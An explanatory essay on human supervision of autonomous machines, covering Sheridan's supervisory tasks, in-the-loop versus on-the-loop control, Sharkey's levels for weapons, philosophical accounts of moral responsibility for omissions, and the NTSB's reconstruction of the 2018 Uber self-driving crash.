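# Human supervision of autonomous systems and the responsibility of the operator

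## What is supervisory control, and what makes a person responsible?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. That person is the supervisor, whom many laws and manuals call the operator. Pilots using an autopilot work this way, as do engineers in power station control rooms and drivers whose cars can steer and brake on their own. When such a machine hurts someone, people quickly turn their attention to the supervisor. Whether the supervisor is responsible depends partly on what supervising involves, which engineers have studied since at least the 1960s, and partly on what responsibility is, which philosophers have argued over since Aristotle.

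### The supervisor's work

Much of the engineering account comes from Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired a workshop on the subject in 1983. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), traces the term to an analogy with the head of an office, who gives general directions to staff. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

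Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of "supervisory control" from a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the results of its own actions and correcting the next action without waiting for the person. In the loose sense, the computer need only translate a person's commands into detailed movements or condense data into a readable display. The strict sense matters more for responsibility because the machine then acts on new information with only a general authorisation.

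A robot lawn mower is a household example of supervisory control. It drives itself around the garden, turns back at the boundary and returns to its dock to charge. The owner is its supervisor, whose work falls into the five tasks on Sheridan's list.

Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. The owner decides which lawn to cut and may rule out evenings, when hedgehogs are active. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means putting the plan into the machine, which the owner does by marking the boundary and entering the schedule. Monitoring means watching normal operation to see whether it is satisfactory and making small adjustments, such as raising the blades when the grass is wet. Intervening means interrupting automatic operation to end a task, begin another or deal with an emergency. The owner presses the stop button, or switches the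 mower off and carries it out of the flower bed. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan. For example, an owner who has twice found the mower stuck under the same shrub moves the boundary.

These tasks feed back into one another at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost at once while monitoring. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan, which takes the longest. An owner may therefore have contributed to an accident well before it happened, by drawing a boundary too close to a path or ignoring a warning the week before.

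An override is an intervention that stops the machine's action or replaces it with the person's own control. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the closing doors. They note that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it at once, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. A good system therefore shows the supervisor only the information needed for a particular decision, and draws attention to failures.

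The number of functions varies, even in Sheridan's own work. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six, with discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function. The extra function matters because a person can watch a mower for an hour without noticing that it has begun to leak oil. Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* also lists diagnosing problems separately. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced software developers working with AI coding agents, programs that plan and carry out changes to software from a short description of the task. They identified seven stages, including waiting, reviewing the result and fixing it by hand. These stages broadly follow Sheridan's cycle, but more of the checking came after the machine had done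 its work.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers often describe a person's role in relation to a machine as in, on or out of the "loop". A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take the critical action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself unless the person stops or overrides it. A person is out of the loop when nobody can stop or redirect the machine once it is running. If a robot mower stays in its dock until its owner taps "yes" on a phone, the owner is in the loop. If it sets off on schedule while the owner sits nearby with a working stop button, the owner is on the loop. If it sets off while the house is empty and the phone connection is down, the owner is out of the loop.

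Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the vague spatial picture with a question about causes: what happens if the person does nothing? When a person is in the loop, the process yields no result without that person's contribution, so they compare the person to a gate. When a person is on the loop, the process yields its result by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. They call this a switch. For example, if the supervisor falls asleep, the mower that needs approval stays in its dock, while the mower on a schedule keeps cutting.

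The test also settles the seemingly ambiguous case of a supervisor who watches attentively and decides to leave the machine alone. If the machine needs that decision before it can act, the supervisor is in the loop, however routine the approval has become. Otherwise, the supervisor is on the loop, and the watching made no difference to what the machine did on that occasion, though it would have if something had gone wrong. So when harm follows, a person in the loop has usually approved the machine's action, while a person on the loop has usually failed to intervene.

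Two weapons systems described in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) show the contrast. The Patriot anti-missile system selects a target using rules set by people, but does not engage until its operator confirms. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, searches, tracks and fires on its own once its crew has activated it, but the supervisor has an abort button.

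One person can have different roles in controlling the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes itself around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct it. Whether the driver is in the loop depends on which action is meant.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems because it communicates little about who controls what. They point out that it confuses a flow of information with a means of control. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants information and does not expect to have to act. The same confusion appears in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where "out of the loop" can also describe a monitor who has lost track of what the machine is doing but may still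 have a working stop button. The complaint is fair, and Baum and Laux accept much of it. The labels describe a person's causal position, not whether that person has the information, skill or authority to use it. For example, someone who approves every request without reading it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

### Sharkey's five levels

A finer scale is commonly used for weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew it up, as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for states discussing autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons. His chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) had already proposed describing weapons by how much supervisory control people keep, rather than sorting them into autonomous and semi-autonomous, partly to make it clearer who is responsible. The levels below come from his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons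 systems*; the last column, added here, gives the person's position relative to the loop.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the choice of target to a person | Deliberates about the target before starting any attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
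| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless someone vetoes it | Has a restricted time to veto | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects a target and starts the attack | Takes no part | Out of the loop |

The step from level 3 to level 4 reverses the default. If the person does nothing, a level 3 system does not attack, but a level 4 system does. Baum and Laux find the same break in an older general scale of automation, where one level has the computer act if the human approves and the next gives the human a limited time to veto. Level 4 belongs on the loop because the person can veto an attack but does not have to approve it.

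Level 4 is only one form of being on the loop, because the definition sets no time limit. The crew of a Phalanx may have seconds to intervene and the owner of a slow mower on an empty lawn may have hours, but both are on the loop. Sharkey rejects level 4 for weapons, in part because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt, but that objection does not apply to a supervisor with plenty of time.

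A weapon does not always have a fixed level of control. Nahavandi cites the Patriot as a system that waits for confirmation, whereas Sharkey uses it to illustrate the mistakes people make when they have to veto quickly. The level probably depends on how the crew is operating the system that day. Forms of control can also be combined. Even at level 1, Sharkey asks that the commander who approved an attack have a way to break it off quickly.

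### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the mower rolls through an open garden gate and injures a neighbour's dog. Several people might say that somebody or something was responsible, but mean different things by "responsible".

They might mean only that the mower contributed to the injury. This is causal responsibility, which doesn't require a mind. Miller (2025), in an article on autonomous weapons, ascribes it to volcanoes and robots as well as to human beings. In this sense, the mower and the gust of wind that opened the gate are both partly responsible.

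They might mean that keeping the mower away from the dog was somebody's job. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a lawyer, who has a responsibility to a client to behave according to certain standards. Lawyers have this responsibility before they have done anything good or bad.

A person is morally responsible for an act, an omission or an outcome if others can properly ask them to answer for it and praise or blame them for it. Miller argues that robots cannot be morally responsible because they cannot recognise a moral reason as a moral reason, and can at best comply with some measurable stand-in for one.

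Legal responsibility consists of the consequences the law attaches to the event, such as a duty to pay the vet or, in graver cases, a punishment. It often follows moral responsibility, but a person can have one without the other. For example, an offence can be strict, which means that a person is liable even if they did not intend the harm and were not reckless or negligent. A legal system could make every owner pay for the harm their mower causes, including owners who had done everything right.

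Some of these senses apply before an event and others after it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility before the event as a duty to guard against some type of harm, which comes from a person's role. Drivers must guard against collisions, and surgeons against harm in the operation. Responsibility after the event means having to answer for what happened. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they hold that the earlier duty determines what a person must answer for. If the owner and a lodger have agreed that the lodger will shut the gate before the mower starts, the lodger is the first person who has to explain why it was open. The owner may still have to explain why there was no second check.

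A person can have to answer for harm without being to blame for it, and much confusion about supervisors comes from treating the two as the same. Baum and colleagues distinguish two good answers, justifications and excuses. A justification shows that there was nothing wrong with the conduct. For example, the owner might have steered the mower into the dog's path because a child was in the other direction. An excuse admits that the conduct fell short but shows that blame would be unfair, perhaps because the owner lacked information that no one could have expected them to find. The owner may also deny that the mower caused the injury, or reply that preventing this sort of harm was not part of an owner's duty. If none of these replies holds, the owner can be blamed. A responsible person can also deserve praise, as when an owner stops the mower a metre short of the dog.

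### Control and knowledge

The usual tests of moral responsibility go back to Aristotle. *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility* (Simkulet, 2015) credits him with the view that people are morally responsible only for what is voluntary. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, an act can fail to be voluntary through force or ignorance. An act is forced when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Ignorance means not knowing the particulars of what one is doing. Aristotle did not let every kind of ignorance excuse, and he mentions with approval that lawmakers doubled the penalty for drunk offenders, since they could have stayed sober.

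The modern version has two conditions, which philosophers usually treat as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one standard interpretation is that the person could have done otherwise. A mower's owner, for example, would need a stop button that worked, was within reach and took effect soon enough. Control comes in degrees, as Miller observes, so a supervisor may have some control but not enough to meet the condition.

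The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was happening and what it would lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. It seems that to blame John, we must suppose he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, its likely consequences and some alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these items. For example, some think John must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think he need only have foreseen that someone could get hurt. The usual requirement is that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

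A person can meet one of the two conditions, knowledge and control, without meeting the other. An owner who sees the mower heading for the dog but has a broken stop button knows about the danger and can't control the mower. If the button works but the owner is looking the other way, the owner has the means of control but doesn't know it is needed. When a machine causes a harm that someone seemingly should answer for, and nobody meets both conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

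The owner who was looking the other way is the harder of these cases, because ignorance can itself be somebody's fault. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, but he loses it if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or walked past a sign that explained the button. He is then to blame for Mary's fall because he is to blame for the earlier failure. Michael Zimmerman has argued that throwing away the booklet is blameworthy only if John knew at the time that it was wrong. If he did not, we have to look for a still earlier failure that he did know was wrong. Often there will be none, so many people whom we ordinarily blame would not be blameworthy.

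Critics reply that the standard is too strict. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never came to mind. For these philosophers, it can be enough that a person has the relevant belief without thinking of it, and some require only that the person could have become aware. This disagreement can decide whether a supervisor whose attention has wandered is blameworthy. Zimmerman's argument requires a moment at which the supervisor knowingly did wrong, for instance by choosing to stop watching. On the most permissive rival view, it is enough that the supervisor could and should have noticed. The familiar phrase "knew or should have known" fits the critics' position.

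## Why is responsibility clear when a supervisor can take full control?

A mower's owner who sees the dog, holds a working stop button and does nothing meets both the control condition and the knowledge condition. Most people would readily hold this owner responsible for the injury. The same reasoning applies to people who supervise cars, aircraft and weapons. It has five premises, and many disputes about supervisors are about whether one of them is true.

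1. The supervisor has a duty to watch the machine and prevent this sort of harm.
2. The supervisor can see the harm coming.
3. The supervisor knows which intervention would prevent it.
4. The supervisor has the time and the working means to intervene.
5. The supervisor does not intervene, and the harm happens.

The supervisor must therefore answer for the harm as something they failed to prevent. They meet the knowledge condition because they see the harm and know the remedy, and they meet the control condition because they have the time and the working means to act.

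Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy a radar truck. The drone flies and selects its target by itself, and an operator supervises it. Sixty seconds before impact, it locks on to an ambulance near the truck. The operator has a live picture and recognises the ambulance with 45 seconds left. An abort command takes three seconds to reach the drone, which needs another seven to turn away, so the operator has 35 seconds to press one button. The operator watches the screen and doesn't press it.

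Responsibility is clear in this case because the usual excuses are all false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists excuses people use to avoid blame, such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice". The operator can't truthfully say either, or claim that the picture was unclear or that watching was somebody else's job. The operator might still have a justification, such as that the drone would have crashed into a crowded market if it had turned away, but the operator is the one who has to give it.

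### When an omission carries responsibility

The operator contributed to the harm by omission, without steering the drone or choosing the ambulance. People omit so many things that most omissions can't matter. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) counts anything a person does not do as an omission. By that definition, we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation, but nobody is responsible for that because nobody could stop it.

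Being able to prevent a harm does not always make someone responsible for it. A dozen people in the building might have been able to reach the abort button in time. We turn to the operator first because stopping the drone was the operator's job, and a job can create a duty similar to the legal duties of parents. In *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, Cyr quotes Randolph Clarke's example of parents who might be guilty of manslaughter because they failed to do something they had a legal duty to do as parents.

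People can be responsible for omissions without having any special role. A man who walks past a drowning child he could easily save has done something wrong. But a passer-by has to help only if he notices the child, whereas a lifeguard has to keep watching the water. A supervisor also has a duty to watch, so "I didn't see it" is a weaker excuse for a supervisor than for a passer-by.

Responsibility also depends on exactly what a person omitted. Fischer separates bodily omissions, which consist only of failing to move one's body in a certain way, from complex omissions, which also involve something in the outside world. Not pressing the button is a bodily omission, and failing to save the ambulance is a complex one. In one of Fischer's examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer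 thinks John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save it. The drone's operator is responsible for both omissions, because pressing the button would have saved the ambulance.

### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose the person watching the screen is a mechanic who has come to repair the air conditioning. The mechanic sees the ambulance and knows what the button does, but doesn't press it. We might think badly of the mechanic, as we do of John. But nobody could have complained if the mechanic had been looking at the air conditioner instead, and a visitor might have good reason to hesitate before touching a weapon's controls. The mechanic bears some responsibility, but less than John, because the mechanic had no duty to supervise the weapon.

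In another case, the operator has the duty again, but the picture freezes just before the drone changes its target. The operator still sees a radar truck and has no reason to abort. This is a good excuse, unless a stopped clock in the corner of the screen should have alerted the operator to the fault. If the picture is working but the operator is looking at a phone, we have to consider the decision to look away and how long anyone can be expected to concentrate on a machine that rarely goes wrong.

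An operator can also see the harm but not know how to stop it. Suppose a software update moved the abort command to a different menu overnight, and the operator spends the 35 seconds looking for it. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever changed the menu without telling the crew. Wood (2026) warns that an operator of autonomous weapons may be able to intervene but not understand the situation or the machine well enough for meaningful control. Wood cites a US Department of Defense policy requiring that trained operators can readily understand such weapons and have clear procedures for switching their functions on and off.

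The effect of time is more gradual. If the drone locks on to the ambulance eight seconds before impact, the operator can't prevent the strike, because the command and the turn together take ten seconds. With 15 seconds' warning, the operator has five seconds to recognise the ambulance and press the button. Only some operators would manage this, so it is unclear whether the premise is true. The argument gives a firm answer only when the operator clearly has enough time.

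The abort command might also be broken. An operator who presses the button and watches the drone fly on has done what the job required. An operator who doesn't know about the fault and never presses the button is harder to judge. Fischer discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alison McIntyre. A forest ranger has a duty to light a backfire, a small fire that burns the timber in the path of a large one, but is too lazy to do it. The ranger doesn't know that the fuel has leaked out of the truck and the matches are wet. McIntyre and Fischer agree that the ranger is not responsible for failing to stop the fire. By the same reasoning, the operator who never presses the button is responsible for not trying to abort, but not for the loss of the ambulance.

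Finally, suppose the operator does intervene, 20 seconds before impact. The drone turns away, so there is no harm to be responsible for. The operator may deserve praise, but might still have to explain waiting 25 seconds after recognising the ambulance.

### What the power to override consists of

Miller, in the article that also compared robots with volcanoes, gives a fuller account of what it takes to override a weapon. There are four conditions:

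- The operator can shut the weapon down.
- The operator can replace the machine's control with human control, for example if the weapon goes haywire.
- The weapon performs much worse under human control in the kind of fighting for which its makers designed it.
- Shutting the weapon down leaves the armed force no worse off than if the operator had never activated machine control.

The first two conditions describe abilities, and the other two describe the drawbacks of using them. The loss of performance explains why an army would let the machine run, although Miller adds that a weapon under machine control may be more likely to harm civilians when many are present.

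The condition about being no worse off is easy to meet in the drone example, because after an abort the army still has its drone and the enemy still has its radar truck. It is harder to meet on a ship. A crew that switches off its automatic guns when enemy aircraft are 20 seconds away might be worse off than if it had been aiming by hand from the start. This gives the ship's operator a reason to hesitate that the drone's operator doesn't have.

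Miller also divides the work among several people. Analysts identify targets, operators fire the weapon, and commanders connect the two. Before a mission, the commanders decide what the weapon may attack, such as all enemy combatants in a certain area. During the mission, the machine selects particular targets within those limits and attacks them after a delay, which gives people a chance to override it. All such weapons are on the loop and would be at level 4 on Sharkey's scale, but Miller distinguishes three kinds by what people can do during the delay.

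### Three kinds of on-the-loop weapon

With some weapons, such as the 60-second drone, the analyst or commander can override the choice of target on every occasion, and the operator or commander can stop the attack. They also have enough information to make what Miller calls "morally informed, reasonably reliable" judgements. The drone's operator is morally responsible for the use of force and its foreseeable consequences, perhaps jointly with the commander and the analyst. This is very close to the responsibility of someone in the loop, because there is time to consider every attack.

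With other weapons, people have time to judge only the engagement as a whole. Miller's example is a ship that uses an automatic anti-aircraft system against a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby. There are too many attackers for people to select and fire at each one, but the crew can decide whether to let the system start and can stop it at any time during the battle. The operator, and perhaps the commander, is responsible for failing to override the system when the situation requires it, and for overriding it when the rules forbid it. Miller's (2025) policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* adds that the analyst may share this responsibility if the machine selected the wrong target.

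Miller doesn't require a separate judgement about each aircraft in such a battle, which limits what the operator has to answer for. If the system mistakes a whole allied squadron for the enemy's, and the operator had received a message that it was friendly, the operator should have stopped the system. But the operator probably had no chance to pick out a single friendly aircraft that strayed into the middle of an enemy squadron. The commanders who decided to deploy the weapon are still jointly responsible for the outcome, good or bad.

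The hardest weapons to assess are those that people can physically stop but whose targets they have no time to judge. Miller imagines a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber about to deliver a massively destructive bomb to a city. Only the weapon is fast enough to select and destroy the target. Civilians are close to the target, so somebody ought to make an informed judgement before the weapon attacks, but nobody has time. The weapon has probably picked the wrong target, but if it has picked the right one and someone stops it, a huge number of people will die.

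Miller calls this an acute moral dilemma and thinks the right answer may vary between military settings. If the commanders jointly decide to use the weapon, they are responsible for what happens. Miller does not repeat the claim that an operator is responsible for failing to override. This omission seems right, because the operator has a stop button but no way of knowing whether to press it. The argument for the clear case can therefore fail even when a person on the loop has a working stop button.

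### Does a responsible supervisor need to be able to do otherwise?

Miller counts the ability to do otherwise as part of human control, as does one standard interpretation of the control condition. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that responsibility does not require this ability, rejecting what he called the principle of alternative possibilities.

In Frankfurt's best-known example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and waits to see what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will force him to decide on it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt would excuse people only if they acted *only because* they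 could not have done otherwise, and that isn't true of Jones.

Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose the drone operator's headset contains a device that would detect and remove any inclination to abort. The operator doesn't care about the ambulance and never has such an inclination, so the device does nothing. The operator could not have aborted the attack, but it would be strange to accept this as an excuse, since the operator would have behaved the same with an ordinary headset.

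Fischer, who developed the theory with Mark Ravizza, explains such cases by distinguishing two types of control. Someone who steers a car to the right has guidance control of its movement. If they could also have steered it to the left, they have regulative control. A learner in a car with dual controls has guidance control without regulative control if the learner steers right and the instructor would have made the car go right anyway had the learner tried to go left. Fischer argues that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

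More exactly, people have guidance control of an action when it comes from a process that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The process must recognise reasons fairly coherently, and there must be at least one possible situation in which it would lead the person to act differently for a good reason. For example, the indifferent operator might have pressed the button if a friend had been in the ambulance. Fischer applies this test to the process that actually produced the behaviour, so we leave out the device in the headset, which wasn't part of that process.

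The second test, which applies to complex omissions, is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had moved differently. With the idle device in the headset, the operator passes both tests and is responsible for the loss of the ambulance, because pressing the button would have saved it. With a broken abort command, the operator fails the second test, because pressing the button would have achieved nothing. Fischer can therefore hold the operator responsible for the loss of the ambulance in the first case and only for not trying in the second, even though the operator could not have saved it in either.

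Swenson (2016) argues in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* that this distinction is hard to defend. Swenson changes the story of John and the sharks in small steps. First, the sharks are in a pen, and an evil observer would release them if John entered the water. Next, there are no sharks, but the observer would give John an irresistible urge to stay on the beach if he seriously considered a rescue. In the last version, John saves the child, and a kind observer would have made him do so if he had thought of refusing. Swenson finds no principled difference between any two neighbouring cases. If the sharks excuse John for failing to save the child, it seems that he deserves no credit for saving the child in the last version, and that Frankfurt was wrong about Jones.

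Clarke would distinguish these cases by the person's intention. He holds that people are responsible for omitting something only if they could have done it had they intended to. The sharks would have stopped John from acting on an intention, whereas the observer who controls his urges would have stopped him from forming one. Swenson objects that Clarke's test has no equivalent for actions. Suppose Jones votes for candidate A, and Black would have stepped in only after Jones had formed an intention to vote for candidate B. If Jones is responsible for voting for A, he should also be responsible for not voting for B, but under Clarke's test he is not. Capes and Swenson (2016) also use omissions to defend a more precise description of Frankfurt's cases, in which Jones is responsible for acting *on his own*, which he could have avoided.

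Cyr accepts Swenson's chain of cases but argues in the opposite direction, that if John deserves credit for the rescue, he is also responsible for failing to save the child when there are sharks in the water. This sounds odd, but Cyr notes that *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Cova, 2017) found people's intuitions about the sharks to be mixed. According to Cyr, Fischer had come to believe by 2017 that responsibility for complex omissions does require the freedom to do otherwise. Cyr replies that, on this view, nobody would be responsible for letting a child starve if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything we do and this takes away our freedom to do otherwise.

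This dispute matters less for supervisors than it might seem. The operator in the original example can abort, decides freely and would have saved the ambulance by pressing the button. Frankfurt, Fischer, Swenson and Cyr could all hold this operator responsible, at least if people are ever free to do otherwise. They disagree about cases in which the override would have failed or something would have stopped the supervisor from trying it. Broken buttons are more common than devices that remove inclinations, so an investigator should find out whether the command would have worked before blaming the operator for the harm.

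### The supervisor who would have let it happen anyway

Some supervisors would not have intervened even with every chance to do so. An operator might truthfully say, "I would never have pressed that button for an enemy ambulance." If the command worked, the operator is admitting fault rather than giving an excuse, because only their own unwillingness kept them from saving the ambulance.

Responsibility is less obvious if the operator was looking at a phone, never saw the ambulance, and would not have pressed the button anyway. This operator still failed to prevent the harm, because the job was to watch *and* intervene, and the ambulance would have survived if the operator had done both. Looking away seems to have made no difference here, though it would have for a kinder operator who would have pressed the button on seeing the ambulance. But both operators failed to prevent the same harm,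 and it would be absurd to excuse the callous one for something we would blame the kinder one for.

However, the callous operator's attitude may not make this failure worse. Frankfurt describes another Jones, who decides to do something but is then so terrified by a threat that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear. His earlier decision may be evidence of his character, but Frankfurt gives it no weight in judging the action because it played no part in what he did. Similarly, an operator who was absorbed in a phone did not act on any willingness to let the ambulance burn. The operator is still responsible for not watching, and the willingness is a good reason to give the job to someone else.

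If the operator saw the ambulance and chose to do nothing, but the command was broken, theories of responsibility differ on what the operator is responsible for. On Fischer's 1997 account, the operator is responsible only for not trying. On Cyr's, the operator can also be responsible for the loss of the ambulance. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, contrast theories based on control with "quality of will" theories, which focus on what people's actions reveal about their values. An operator whose command is broken can show as much disregard for the people in the ambulance as one whose command works. A disciplinary board could reasonably treat the two alike for neglecting their duty, but distinguish them when it asks who could have prevented the deaths.

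### Why clear responsibility need not be sole responsibility

Suppose the manufacturer's tests had shown that the drone sometimes mistakes ambulances for radar trucks, and the commander had read the warning but sent the drone to a street beside a hospital anyway. The operator would still be responsible, because the operator had 35 seconds to press the button. But the manufacturer would have to explain why it supplied a drone with a known fault, and the commander would have to explain the choice of street.

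One person's responsibility for a death does not decrease because others are also responsible. Suppose a second operator was watching the same picture, had a separate working abort button, and also did nothing. Either operator could have saved the ambulance alone, so the second operator's failure does not make the first's any smaller. Compensation can be divided, however, because the victims' losses come to a fixed total, which a court may split among those who have to pay.

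Miller calls this kind of shared responsibility "joint responsibility". Each person is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the outcome. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, analysts confirm it from a drone's pictures, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are jointly responsible for killing the man. The order may reduce the operator's responsibility, but it does not necessarily remove it. Miller extends joint responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew, or should have known, that a weapon would behave unpredictably, and suggests building such shared duties into people's jobs in advance.

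Commanders can be responsible even if they never touch the controls. Wood applies guidance control to an office thermostat. In the example, Wood sets the temperature, and the smart thermostat then cools the room because Wood is wearing a thick sweater. A visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat can't take account of this, but Wood could have, so Wood is responsible for forgetting the colleague. A commander who decides where a drone may fly and what it may attack has similar control, even if someone else holds the abort button.

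The commander might reply that the operator was there to catch mistakes. This is reasonable if the operator had a clear picture of the situation, a working abort command and enough time to use it. But if the commander knew that the warning would come eight seconds before impact and that an abort takes ten, the commander had no safeguard to rely on.

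## What have courts decided when a supervising driver failed to intervene?

Drivers of partly automated cars have better control than most operators of weapons, because they sit at the controls, see the road directly and can brake or steer at any moment. American prosecutors have been able to win convictions when such drivers failed to intervene. It has been harder to settle what the carmakers are responsible for.

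A criminal court decides whether someone committed an offence, while a civil court decides who must pay for a loss and can divide the amount between several parties. Neither court's job is to decide who is morally responsible, although both look at much of the same evidence.

### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo the company had modified to drive itself along mapped routes, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take control in an emergency.

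The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
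| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
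| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds back its brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel to the left |
| 0.7 after impact | Under manual control | Brakes |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed as she walked across the road, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

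Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but the software gave no alert when it began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. In an emergency like this one, the car in effect relied on Vasquez alone to brake.

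Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB calculated that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car was leaving a bend when it first detected her, and drivers in a bend don't usually look that far outside their lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the adjacent lane. In a test at the site, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.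 The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that the road was lit well enough but not how quickly an ordinary driver would have reacted.

Vasquez therefore had much less time than the drone operator, who had 35 seconds to press a button. She probably had enough time to intervene, but only if she was already watching.

### What Uber contributed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs.

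Uber had removed several safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive driver. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so its results were probably too favourable, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

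About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away. The company filmed its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

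Like a commander who sends out a drone, Uber could say that the supervisor was there to catch the machine's mistakes. But Uber had reason to know that some of its supervisors weren't watching, and it had made their attention more important by removing the other safeguards.

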